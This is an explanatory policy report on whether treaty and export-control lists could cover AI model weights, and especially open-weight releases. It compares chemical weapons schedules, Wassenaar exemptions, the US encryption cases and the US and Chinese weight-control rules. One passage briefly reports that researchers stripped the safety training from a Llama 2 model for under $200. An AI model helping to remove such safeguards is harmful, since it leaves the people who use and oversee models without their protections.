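# Published and Open-Weight Models under Treaty Lists of Controlled Weights

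## What is a list of controlled model weights?

A list of controlled model weights would be an annex to a treaty on artificial intelligence. It would name trained AI models, or describe them by technical thresholds, and set conditions on who may make, hold or transfer them. The idea comes from arms control and export control, where governments have long kept such lists for chemicals, machines and technical data. Model weights fit this pattern awkwardly because they are computer files, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, after which no one can recall them.

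No AI treaty with such a list appears to be in force. The UN's long-running talks on AI in warfare concern weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and even on those, agreement is distant. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a plan to spend two more years on a possible accord and no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* (Goldberg) notes that governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Without some agreement on that, a list of dangerous items is hard to write. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no international consensus on published models. Evidence on how a weight list would work therefore has to come from national rules, older treaties, measurements of published models and proposals that no government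 has yet adopted.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It turns text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions. Large models have billions of weights or more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. At one byte each, those weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

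Training is the expensive part. Whoever has the finished file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating any of it.

Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send questions and receive answers without ever holding the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and anyone may download them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a closed model to a helper you deal with on a company's terms and an open model to a helper you take home.

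People often call these downloadable models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review by experts, uses the term "open-weight" for most of them, including Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, because their developers don't release the training code and data. The distinction matters to someone who wants to rebuild a model from scratch, but much less to a control list, since the weights are enough to run and change the model. The remaining obstacle is hardware. Some open-weight models need specialised machines, while others run on a personal device, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

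According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, limit how much they use it, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer has none of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. If the models had been open-weight, Anthropic could not have switched off the copies people had already downloaded.

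A person who holds the file can also train the model further, merge it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper machines, creating a derivative model that the original developer may never hear about. They can also remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

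Supporters of open release don't really dispute any of this, only what to do about it. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that organisations need models they can adapt and run on their own terms, and that defenders against cyberattack need tools as good as the attackers'. They also conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace (Microsoft's copy of the letter, 2026).

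### How a control list works

A control list consists of an item, a threshold and a duty. The item is what the law regulates, the threshold is the amount or capability at which the law applies, and the duty is what the holder must then do, which may be to report the item, ask permission or give it up.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 member states, illustrates these parts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it. The treaty bans chemical weapons by their purpose, and also sorts particular chemicals into three schedules so that inspectors know what to look for. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria, which weigh a chemical's danger against its peaceful uses. Schedule 1 includes sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which the textile industry uses in dyeing but which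 can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas that the plastics industry uses in bulk. These examples and their uses come from *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by two OPCW officials, Rautenbach and Kumar.

The duties are looser for chemicals with more peaceful uses. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets them out in detail, and the table lists the main ones for the three example chemicals.

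| | Sarin (Schedule 1) | Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) | Phosgene (Schedule 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | 1 tonne for all Schedule 1 chemicals together | None | None |
| A plant must declare its activity | At almost any scale; laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine are exempt | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 30 tonnes a year |
| Inspectors may visit | Every declared facility | Above 10 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
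| Who may receive it from abroad | Member states only, after 30 days' notice, with no onward transfer | Member states only | Member states, and non-members that supply an end-use certificate |

The drafters also tried to prevent evasion. The entry that covers sarin describes a whole family of chemicals, with side chains of up to ten carbon atoms, so a chemist who swaps one of these side chains for another still has a listed chemical. The OPCW gives sarin and soman as two examples from this family.

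A weight list built to this pattern would have a model's weights as the item. Lawmakers would probably base the threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP. They have already used it in rules about what developers must report or assess. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. The duty might be to get a licence for each transfer, or not to transfer the weights at all.

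A training-compute threshold for weights is weaker than a quantity threshold for chemicals. An inspector can weigh thiodiglycol, but would have to rely on the developer's records to learn how much compute went into a model, because the finished weights file bears no reliable mark of it. Training compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Toh and Jain call it coarse and add that its link to capability drifts as training methods become more efficient, so a model below the threshold may one day do what a model above it does now.

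### When the item is a file

Chemical disarmament dealt with physical things that could be counted. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents after 1997, and all of it has since been destroyed, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors verified the destruction of 74 of them. The agents and facilities were in known places, and destroying a tonne of sarin under inspection left the world with one tonne less.

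None of this carries over to weights. A ceiling of one tonne has no counterpart, because a single copy gives its holder the whole capability, and anyone who has it can easily make another. Destruction also proves little, because an inspector who watches a laboratory delete a model cannot tell whether another copy exists.

The movement of weights is also harder to detect than the movement of chemicals. In 2008 the convention's members defined "import" and "export", for their declarations, as the physical movement of a chemical from one state's territory to another's. That definition gives customs officers a role, and the OPCW trains them for it together with the World Customs Organization. It also lets the OPCW compare one state's declared exports with another's declared imports. Rautenbach and Kumar admit that these figures often don't match, even for drums of liquid that cross a border on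 a truck. A file of weights can cross a border without passing through customs, and the sender still has the original, so an auditor would find no shortfall in the sender's stock.

Listed weights would also be harder to recognise than listed chemicals. A laboratory can test whether a sample belongs to the sarin family, but further training can change every number in a weights file. The drafters of a weight list would therefore need some equivalent of the side-chain rule to decide when a derivative model still counts as the listed one. The list would also need frequent updates. The convention's members first changed the chemical schedules in 2019, twenty-two years after the treaty took effect. Kimi K3 was only about two months old when Hedlin named it among the most capable open-weight models in September 2026. If a treaty listed models by name and amended its list as slowly as the chemical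 schedules, the list would be out of date within a year.

The contrast has limits, because the largest models run on physical machines in known buildings. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against closing off open models, still grants that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable goods, and chips are both. The files also have to be stored somewhere. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that a bad actor would need either a hosting site like Hugging Face to get a banned model or a cloud company like Amazon to run it, and that US law can reach all of these firms. This argument is fair for large models and casual users, but much less persuasive for a model small enough to run on a personal device, a host outside US jurisdiction, or anyone who saved a copy before the ban.

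### Why publication is the hard case

When a developer sends weights privately to one customer, the transaction still resembles ordinary trade, with a sender, a recipient and perhaps a contract. A licensing officer can ask who the recipient is and what they want the model for. If the officer refuses a license, the customer goes without the weights, at least until someone else sells or leaks them.

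Publishing a model leaves no specific recipient to assess. By contrast, a non-member state must supply a certificate before it can receive phosgene. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the certificate must state that the buyer will use the chemical only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on, and must give the type and quantity, the end use, and the name and address of each end user. A developer who uploads a model to a public site cannot provide any of this information. The upload makes the model available to everyone at once, including recipients who would have been refused a licence. A licensing officer, who usually decides on each applicant separately, can make only one decision for all of them and cannot reverse it if it is wrong.

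Licence terms restore little control over published weights. Developers often forbid certain uses, but they have little means of enforcing this against unknown users abroad. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's terms prohibited it.

Most older control regimes exempt information that is already public. If an AI treaty copied this exemption, a developer could free a model from the controls by publishing its weights. Without the exemption, the treaty would forbid people to hold or share a file that very many of them might already have.

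### The questions for a treaty

How much a weight list could achieve depends on three things. One is whether a treaty could list weights only before their release, while the developer still holds every copy and a specific party can be given a duty. A government would then have to know about the model in time, and the moment of release would need a workable definition.

A list of controlled weights cannot take away what people can already do with weights they have downloaded. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only some months, as recent estimates for cyber skills suggest, then controlling the closed models may delay the spread of their capabilities by only those months, unless the control also stops the next open release.

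The last question is whether review before release, in which the developer or an outside body assesses a model before its weights are published, could serve the same purpose as a list. Review suits publication better than licensing each recipient, because the reviewer has to judge only the model and not who will receive it, which is impossible to know. But people who download the weights can make other versions that the reviewer has not tested.

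## Why do export controls exempt published information?

Export controls use a few standard sentences to exempt published information. One widely shared version is in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). The arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agree on a common list of arms and civilian goods with military uses. It isn't a treaty, and each member enforces the list through its own law, so the exemption's wording matters mainly because national rules repeat it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) copies the exemption into EU law almost word for word.

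### What the notes exempt

Two notes at the front of the Wassenaar list exempt some technology and software from control. Under the General Technology Note, controls cover technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, meaning only the part responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. The note exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, software that shops sell without restriction and buyers can install without much help, and the minimum code needed to run an item that already has an export licence.

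Under the Wassenaar definition, technology or software is "in the public domain" if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so the term can cover works that someone owns, unlike in copyright law. The GNU Project, which develops free software, read the definition as covering programs that are copyrighted but free to share, though it warned that no lawyer had checked its reading.

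Most open-weight releases would probably meet this definition, if weights are technology or software at all. A licence that forbids military use restricts what people do with the file, not whom they give it to. A licence that forbids passing the file to certain people is a harder case. The definition also sets no condition on who made the item available or whether they had any right to, so a model that a thief posts online fits it about as well as one its developer released.

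The public-domain line in the software note is the same in the 2022 edition as in the Wassenaar Arrangement (1998) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2000), although the members still revise the list, most recently at their 2025 plenary according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. A treaty drafter who used the standard language today would be copying text written before anyone published large language models.

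### How the other regimes differ

Other groups of supplier states keep lists for particular weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes China, covers nuclear goods. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, circulated the group's dual-use list in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). The list for missiles and drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). The Australia Group covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, and its controls apply to European exporters through the EU list. All of these lists exempt published technology, but not all of them exempt published software.

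| Controls | Published technology | Published software |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar dual-use list | Exempt | Exempt |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group dual-use list | Exempt | Exempt |
| Australia Group controls, as the EU applies them | Exempt | Exempt |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Exempt | Exempt only if general-purpose and mass-market |
| EU list, nuclear category | Exempt | No exemption for publication |

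The missile regime's note on software includes the usual exemption for the public domain, but limits the whole note to general-purpose, mass-market software. Under that wording, a program written to guide a missile stays on the list even after someone posts it online. The EU's note on nuclear software exempts only the minimum code needed to install, run or repair an item that already has a licence.

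Whether a treaty exempts published weights could therefore depend on how it classifies them. All of these precedents would support an exemption if the treaty treated weights as technology, but if it treated them as software, its drafters could cite two precedents for keeping dangerous items under control after publication.

### Does the first publication need permission?

The international definitions describe something that "has been made available", but they don't settle whether the person who first makes it available needs a licence. National law has to settle that, and the United States has two rules on it.

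The Commerce Department's export rules cover civilian goods with military uses. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Examples include open subscriptions, libraries, conferences that anyone interested may attend, and posting on a public website. A manuscript counts as published as soon as its author sends it to a journal's foreign reviewers, provided the author intends it to be published if accepted. The same clause mentions computer-readable datasets and algorithms. Published material is outside the export rules, so nobody needs a licence to send it anywhere.

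The section does not require approval for the first posting. A company that needs a licence to send unclassified technology to a particular foreign customer can therefore put the same technology on its website for everyone without one. Older US rules counted software as published only if it was free or cost no more than copying and distribution. The current definition, which has no such limit, dates from *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs these controls.

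The State Department's rules for weapons, known as ITAR, are stricter on this point. Their definition of the public domain also covers information available through bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences, but the broadest route, public release in any form, counts only after approval by the responsible US government agency. In 2015 the State Department proposed to spell out that anyone releasing controlled technical data for the first time needs authorisation. The proposal met strong objections, and the department did not adopt it. Justice Department lawyers had already advised in 1978 that using the arms rules to license private researchers' publications on cryptography would violate the First Amendment.

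The Commerce rule has two exceptions, both for files that do something when a machine runs them. One is encryption software. The other is a file posted online that is ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. That file stays controlled no matter how many people have downloaded it, but the exception does not cover every published fact about how guns work.

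The gun exception is probably the closest existing model for a rule on published weights, because a weights file in a standard format is also ready to load, and the programs that run it are often free. But the gun exception covers files for making a narrow class of object, whereas a language model's weights can help with both homework and a cyberattack. The exception shows that regulators can write such a clause, but it doesn't show whether the clause works.

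### Is a file of numbers "information"?

Wassenaar defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into that form. Weights don't fit this definition well because they are numbers, not instructions. A separate and usually much smaller program multiplies them with its input. That program and the weights together look more like software than the weights do alone.

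The definition of technology fits weights better. It means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, in forms such as blueprints, formulae and tables. A weights file is in effect a very large table, and nobody can use the model without it. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* described AI models as software programs and weights as numerical parameters. It gave certain closed weights the list number 4E091, in which the letter E marks technology.

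Weights can be legally classified this way, but they aren't much like the other things in the category. A blueprint helps an engineer who understands it, and the engineer still has to build the machine. Weights are closer in function to the machine than to the blueprint, because hardly anyone reads them to learn how to do something, and a computer has the capability once it loads them.

The drafters may have meant to exempt more than information people can read, since they also exempted published software, and people run compiled software without reading it. A better objection to exempting published weights is that the drafters could usually rely on another barrier. Published software for a controlled machine tool is of little use without the machine tool, which still needs a licence. The need for advanced chips is a similar barrier for the largest models, but not for a model small enough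 to run on a laptop.

### Futility and open science

The notes don't include a justification for the exemption, but the plainest one is that it is futile to stop an exporter from sending a document that the customer can read in a library. Once many people have copies of a weights file, this reasoning applies to it about as strongly as to a scientific paper. But it doesn't justify allowing the first upload, because a licence requirement could still keep an unreleased file from people who should not have it. The Commerce Department's general rule therefore goes further than futility alone can justify.

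A broader version of the argument concerns rival models rather than copies. If foreign developers publish equally good weights, a control on American ones achieves little. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires US officials to weigh an emerging technology's development abroad before controlling it, along with the control's effect on American development and how well it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. But the strength of the argument depends on how far foreign models lag behind American ones, which changes from month to month. It therefore supports checking before each control, rather than permanently exempting anything published.

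The second reason is open science. The Wassenaar list exempts "basic scientific research", defined as work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena rather than for a specific practical aim. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, and Dutch officials once demanded an export licence for a paper on the H5N1 bird flu virus. A commercial model trained to write code and answer customers would mostly count as practical.

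A rule could control model weights but exempt papers about models, which could leave most of the written literature untouched. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that a model's design and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while the trained weights are valuable property. Controlling weights would still hinder some research, because researchers who study what happens inside a model need the weights themselves, and a hosted service that returns only answers is a poor substitute. The scientific case for publishing weights is therefore real, but it is closer to the case for sharing laboratory equipment than to the case for publishing results.

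### The encryption cases

The third reason is free expression, and the United States tested it on software in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. American law at the time treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it required a State Department licence.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges, so no court decided whether he had broken the law. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable version of the program, as a book, which exporters could ship freely. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program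 from them.

At the end of 1996 the government moved control of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept the distinction between print and computer files. The usual exemption for published software did not apply to encryption code. The code also had its own definition of "export", which still appears in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2001). Putting the code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the owner took adequate steps to keep them out.

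In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had devised and its source code. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The judges held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. They found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer, and the courts could not review a refusal. The panel did not hold that all software is expressive, and it did not rule on object code, the compiled form that machines execute.

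That decision is not a precedent, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then changed its rules, and a district judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code but needed a licence to export the programs in electronic form. He lost in the district court, which regarded the code as mainly functional. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for his region reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that code has a function as well as expressing ideas, and that national security could justify some regulation. Because the rules had just changed, the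 judges sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were lawful.

American courts have treated source code as speech, but these two cases left no binding ruling that stops the government from requiring a licence to publish it. The reasoning also fits weights poorly, because the judges relied on the fact that people write and read source code. Training produces weights automatically, and nobody could follow an argument by reading them. PGP's source code was exported as a printed book, but this would be impractical for a large model. At a thousand numbers to a page, Kimi K3 would need 2.8 billion pages.

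One argument for treating published weights as expression is that the developer is sharing research results in the form that other researchers can use. The Commerce rule also mentions datasets and "some other representation of knowledge". A court might accept that publishing weights is expression and still uphold a narrow control because of what the file can do. No appeals court appears to have decided the question for weights. A treaty would not avoid the constitutional question, because the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court case *Reid v. Covert* (1957) rejected the idea that a treaty could free the government from the Bill of Rights.

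### What replaced the encryption controls

Regulators, rather than judges, settled the issue. In September 1999 the US government announced a policy of technical review of encryption products before sale and reports after export. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) then allowed exports of any encryption product to non-government users and of retail products to everyone. It also let people post public source code without prior review if they told the government where it was. A later notice in the Federal Register (2000) extended this to compiled software that was free of charge and gave exporters an email address for notifications.

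Published code was thus regulated less strictly than commercial products, which still went through review. The permission remains in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technology and software* (2016) provisions, and since 2021 most people who publish standard encryption code have not had to send the email.

Most other countries had never needed this compromise. The Wassenaar list of December 1998 did not extend its exemption for retail software to encryption, but it still exempted encryption software in the public domain. The United States had been controlling published code that the Wassenaar list did not cover.

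The episode is often cited as proof that governments can't control software, which is roughly right for encryption. A competent programmer abroad could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, so withholding the American version caused little delay. Frontier model weights are different because a rival needs enormous computing power, as well as the idea, to produce its own. Controls on unreleased weights could therefore delay the spread of a capability much more than controls on encryption code could. The encryption precedent applies much better to weights that have already been released.

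Notification is the part a weights treaty could most easily borrow. It would give governments a record of what had been published and where. But it would give them no power to refuse publication, and under the American rule a publisher could send the email at the moment of posting.

### Lists of substances

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no public-domain exemption of this kind, because its schedules list only toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. A published synthesis route for a nerve agent is not a scheduled item, so the convention's quantity limits, declaration requirements and transfer rules don't apply to it. But the convention forbids its members to help anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons, so a government that gave the route to a weapons programme would break the treaty.

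Controls on know-how come instead from export lists. The EU list covers technology for making controlled chemicals and equipment, but exempts anything in the public domain. Governments can tolerate a public recipe because someone who has it still needs precursors, equipment and skill.

A weights list modelled on the chemical schedules would have to place weights on one side of this division. If weights count as the substance, the schedules have no publication exemption that the list could adopt, and publishing weights online would break the transfer rules of all three schedules because the upload would also reach people in states outside the treaty. Such a list could stop a first release, but if it covered models already published, everyone who had downloaded one would hold a controlled item.

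If weights count as the recipe, the schedules would leave them out and governments would control the chips needed to run them instead. That follows the logic of the chemical treaty more closely, but it could work only for models that need a data centre.

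## How do US and Chinese weight controls treat open releases?

The United States and China have each written an export control on model weights, and both texts exempt weights that are already public. Neither has really been tested, because the US government rescinded its version without ever enforcing it, and China's is still a draft, apart from an interim duty to register exports. They differ mainly on the first upload of a new model. The US text did not restrict it, while the Chinese draft treats it as an export that needs a licence, which officials would grant automatically.

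### What the US entry covered

The US entry, 4E091, was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule took effect on 13 January, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, but companies had until 15 May to comply. The entry listed the weights of any AI model that took 10^26 or more operations to train, and a company needed a licence to send such weights to any foreign country. Recipients based in 18 allied countries and territories could usually rely on an exception, subject to security conditions. For most other recipients, officials would start from a presumption that the licence should be denied.

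The Bureau chose 10^26 partly because it thought a lower threshold would be futile. Copies of smaller models were already stored worldwide, and foreign developers offered similar ones. The Bureau called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures if they became available.

The rule also explained how to count operations. For a simple model, the total is six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of training data. For each piece of data, every weight takes two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and sorting the data did not.

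A further counting rule covered models trained on other models' output. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that source model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. For example, a new model might need 2 × 10^25 operations and be trained mostly on the unpublished output of a closed model that needed 9 × 10^25. Its total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, so it would need a licence. If the source model were open-weight, its training would not count and the new model would be far below the threshold.

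The entry also applied to some foreign models. If a developer outside the United States used advanced chips covered by US export law to train a model above the threshold, the weights came under US law wherever they went. A note in the regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended this to later fine-tuned or compressed versions.

### Why the entry spared open weights

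Note 1 to the entry excluded published weights, using the general definition of "published" in US export law. Published technology is outside the Bureau's rules anyway, but the Bureau also gave reasons for the exclusion. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had efficient methods they did not share. It concluded that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The beneficiaries it mentioned included small groups that study safety and cyber defence, small companies that build products such as translation software, and governments that want to examine the models for themselves.

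Most of this reasoning depends on how strong open models were in January 2025. The Bureau recognised that, and wrote that it was "not today imposing controls on open-weight models" but would keep watching the risks. But the note had no expiry date or capability limit. If someone had published a far more dangerous model, its weights would immediately have been outside the entry, and a later amendment could have affected only later releases.

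Developers also needed no license for the first upload. The Bureau explained that the rule allowed open weights "to be published without a license", which fits the general US rule on publication. An American company with an unreleased model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would probably have been refused a license to send the weights to one customer in India, but it could have posted them publicly without a license.

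The Bureau seems to have relied on commercial interest to prevent this. It called weights the most valuable and closely guarded part of a model, which was a fair description for the leading American companies but fits Chinese developers much less well. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that Chinese developers have gained trust and worldwide users by publishing their weights, at a cost in revenue. An exemption that depends on developers wanting secrecy gives no protection if a leading developer publishes its weights to gain users.

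### A threshold that rises with open models

Note 2 also exempted closed models that took fewer operations to train than it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert weights weaker than those that anyone could download.

Since the entry never applied below 10^26, a closed model needed a licence only if its training compute reached both 10^26 and M. Note 1 contained a similar sliding test for derivative models. Someone could train a published model further, keep the result private and still be outside the entry, provided the further training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of M, whichever was higher. (The Bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has 2.5.)

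| Operations needed to match the best published model (M) | A closed model needs a licence from | Allowance for further training of a published model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

Both tests start to move only when M passes 10^26, because a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. In practice, someone would have to publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, although a developer with unusually efficient secret methods could push M past that level with less. ChinaTalk reports that Epoch AI, which tracks training compute, estimates the largest Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Unless a developer elsewhere has published a much larger model, the threshold would still be 10^26 today.

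The allowance for derivatives was even further from having any effect. The entry counted all of a model's training, including that of the model it came from, so a derivative with a total below 10^26 operations was outside the entry anyway. The allowance mattered only if the published model had itself taken at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train.

If a company had published a model above the threshold, it would have loosened the controls on all its competitors. Suppose the model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and others could match it only with the same amount. Its weights would have been exempt, and so would those of every closed model below 2 × 10^26. The allowance for derivatives would have doubled to 5 × 10^25, and developers who trained new models on its output could have stopped counting the operations used to train the published model.

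This is reasonable if a closed model trained with less compute than the best open model is also weaker. But the Bureau had said that closed developers got more capability from the same compute by using unpublished methods. A developer with such methods could spend 1.5 × 10^26 operations on a model stronger than anything public and still fall below an M of 2 × 10^26. The note also prevented M from falling as training methods improved, which gave exporters certainty but would have made the exemption more generous over time. Comparing the closed model's benchmark results with those of the best published model would avoid both problems, but would lead to more argument about which benchmarks to use.

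In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau released a rule on remote access to chips that formally rescinded the earlier rule, which it wrote "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

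### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may export only with a licence or not at all. China has kept this catalogue since 2001 and in recent years has used it mainly for fields such as rare earths and battery materials. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) points out that the catalogue is separate from China's controls on civilian goods with military uses.

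The proposed entry on large models would require a licence to export their core technology, including weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs and methods for making training or use more efficient. The US entry listed only weights. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights but keeps its training code private would still hold controlled technology.

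A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading" level, which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The first test has the same threshold as the US entry, and ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October 2026. Epoch AI counts four Chinese models that meet the second test, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

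The two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers build their largest models with a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each piece of text. The name of another of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. By the US counting formula, such a model would need about 175 trillion pieces of training data to reach 10^26 operations, compared with only about 7 trillion for a model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters every time. A compute threshold alone would therefore miss most of what China's developers can make. But a developer can avoid a parameter threshold by building a model just below 2 trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk notes.

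The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, and the ranking may be for overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or global usage. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives the example of DeepInfer, a system for running models faster that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft covers technology for running models faster, and DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that was then first on OpenRouter, a widely used ranking of models by usage.

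The top-ten test may also miss many open releases. A model usually has no public rank until people can use it, so if its developer starts by posting the weights, they are already public by the time the model is ranked. The test would work better on a model that its developer first offers as a hosted service and publishes later. It also has the opposite effect to the US ranking. Under 4E091, a strong published model could remove closed models from control. Under the Chinese draft, a high rank places a model under control, and a rival's release removes it only by pushing it out of the top ten.

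### Already public, or about to be

The Chinese draft controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic publication, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' report *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This exemption corresponds to Note 1 of the US entry.

If a new open release met one of the tests, it would count as an export of restricted technology, and the developer would need a licence. The ministry proposes to grant these licences automatically for open-source AI, and the spokesperson said that exports could go ahead upon registration. Chinese companies would get similar treatment for some other activities, such as running their own computing centres abroad and doing joint research with foreign partners.

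How much this would hinder open releases depends on a procedure that does not exist yet. Colville notes that China has used automatic licences for goods since 2004 but never for technology. The ministry has described the new process as "immediate reporting and export", while an automatic licence for goods usually takes ten working days. Even ten days would be a small delay for a model that took months to train. He concludes that the aim is probably to monitor open releases, not to obstruct them, which fits a government that has made open-source AI part of its strategy.

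The arrangement resembles the emails that Americans once had to send when they posted encryption code, except that Chinese officials could withhold the licence. Colville warns that they could later use this power to delay or block releases of the best models. He recalls that in 2025 China processed ordinary licences for rare earths so slowly that supplies abroad were severely disrupted. The United States would have needed a new rule to stop an open release under 4E091, whereas China might only have to stop granting one kind of licence automatically.

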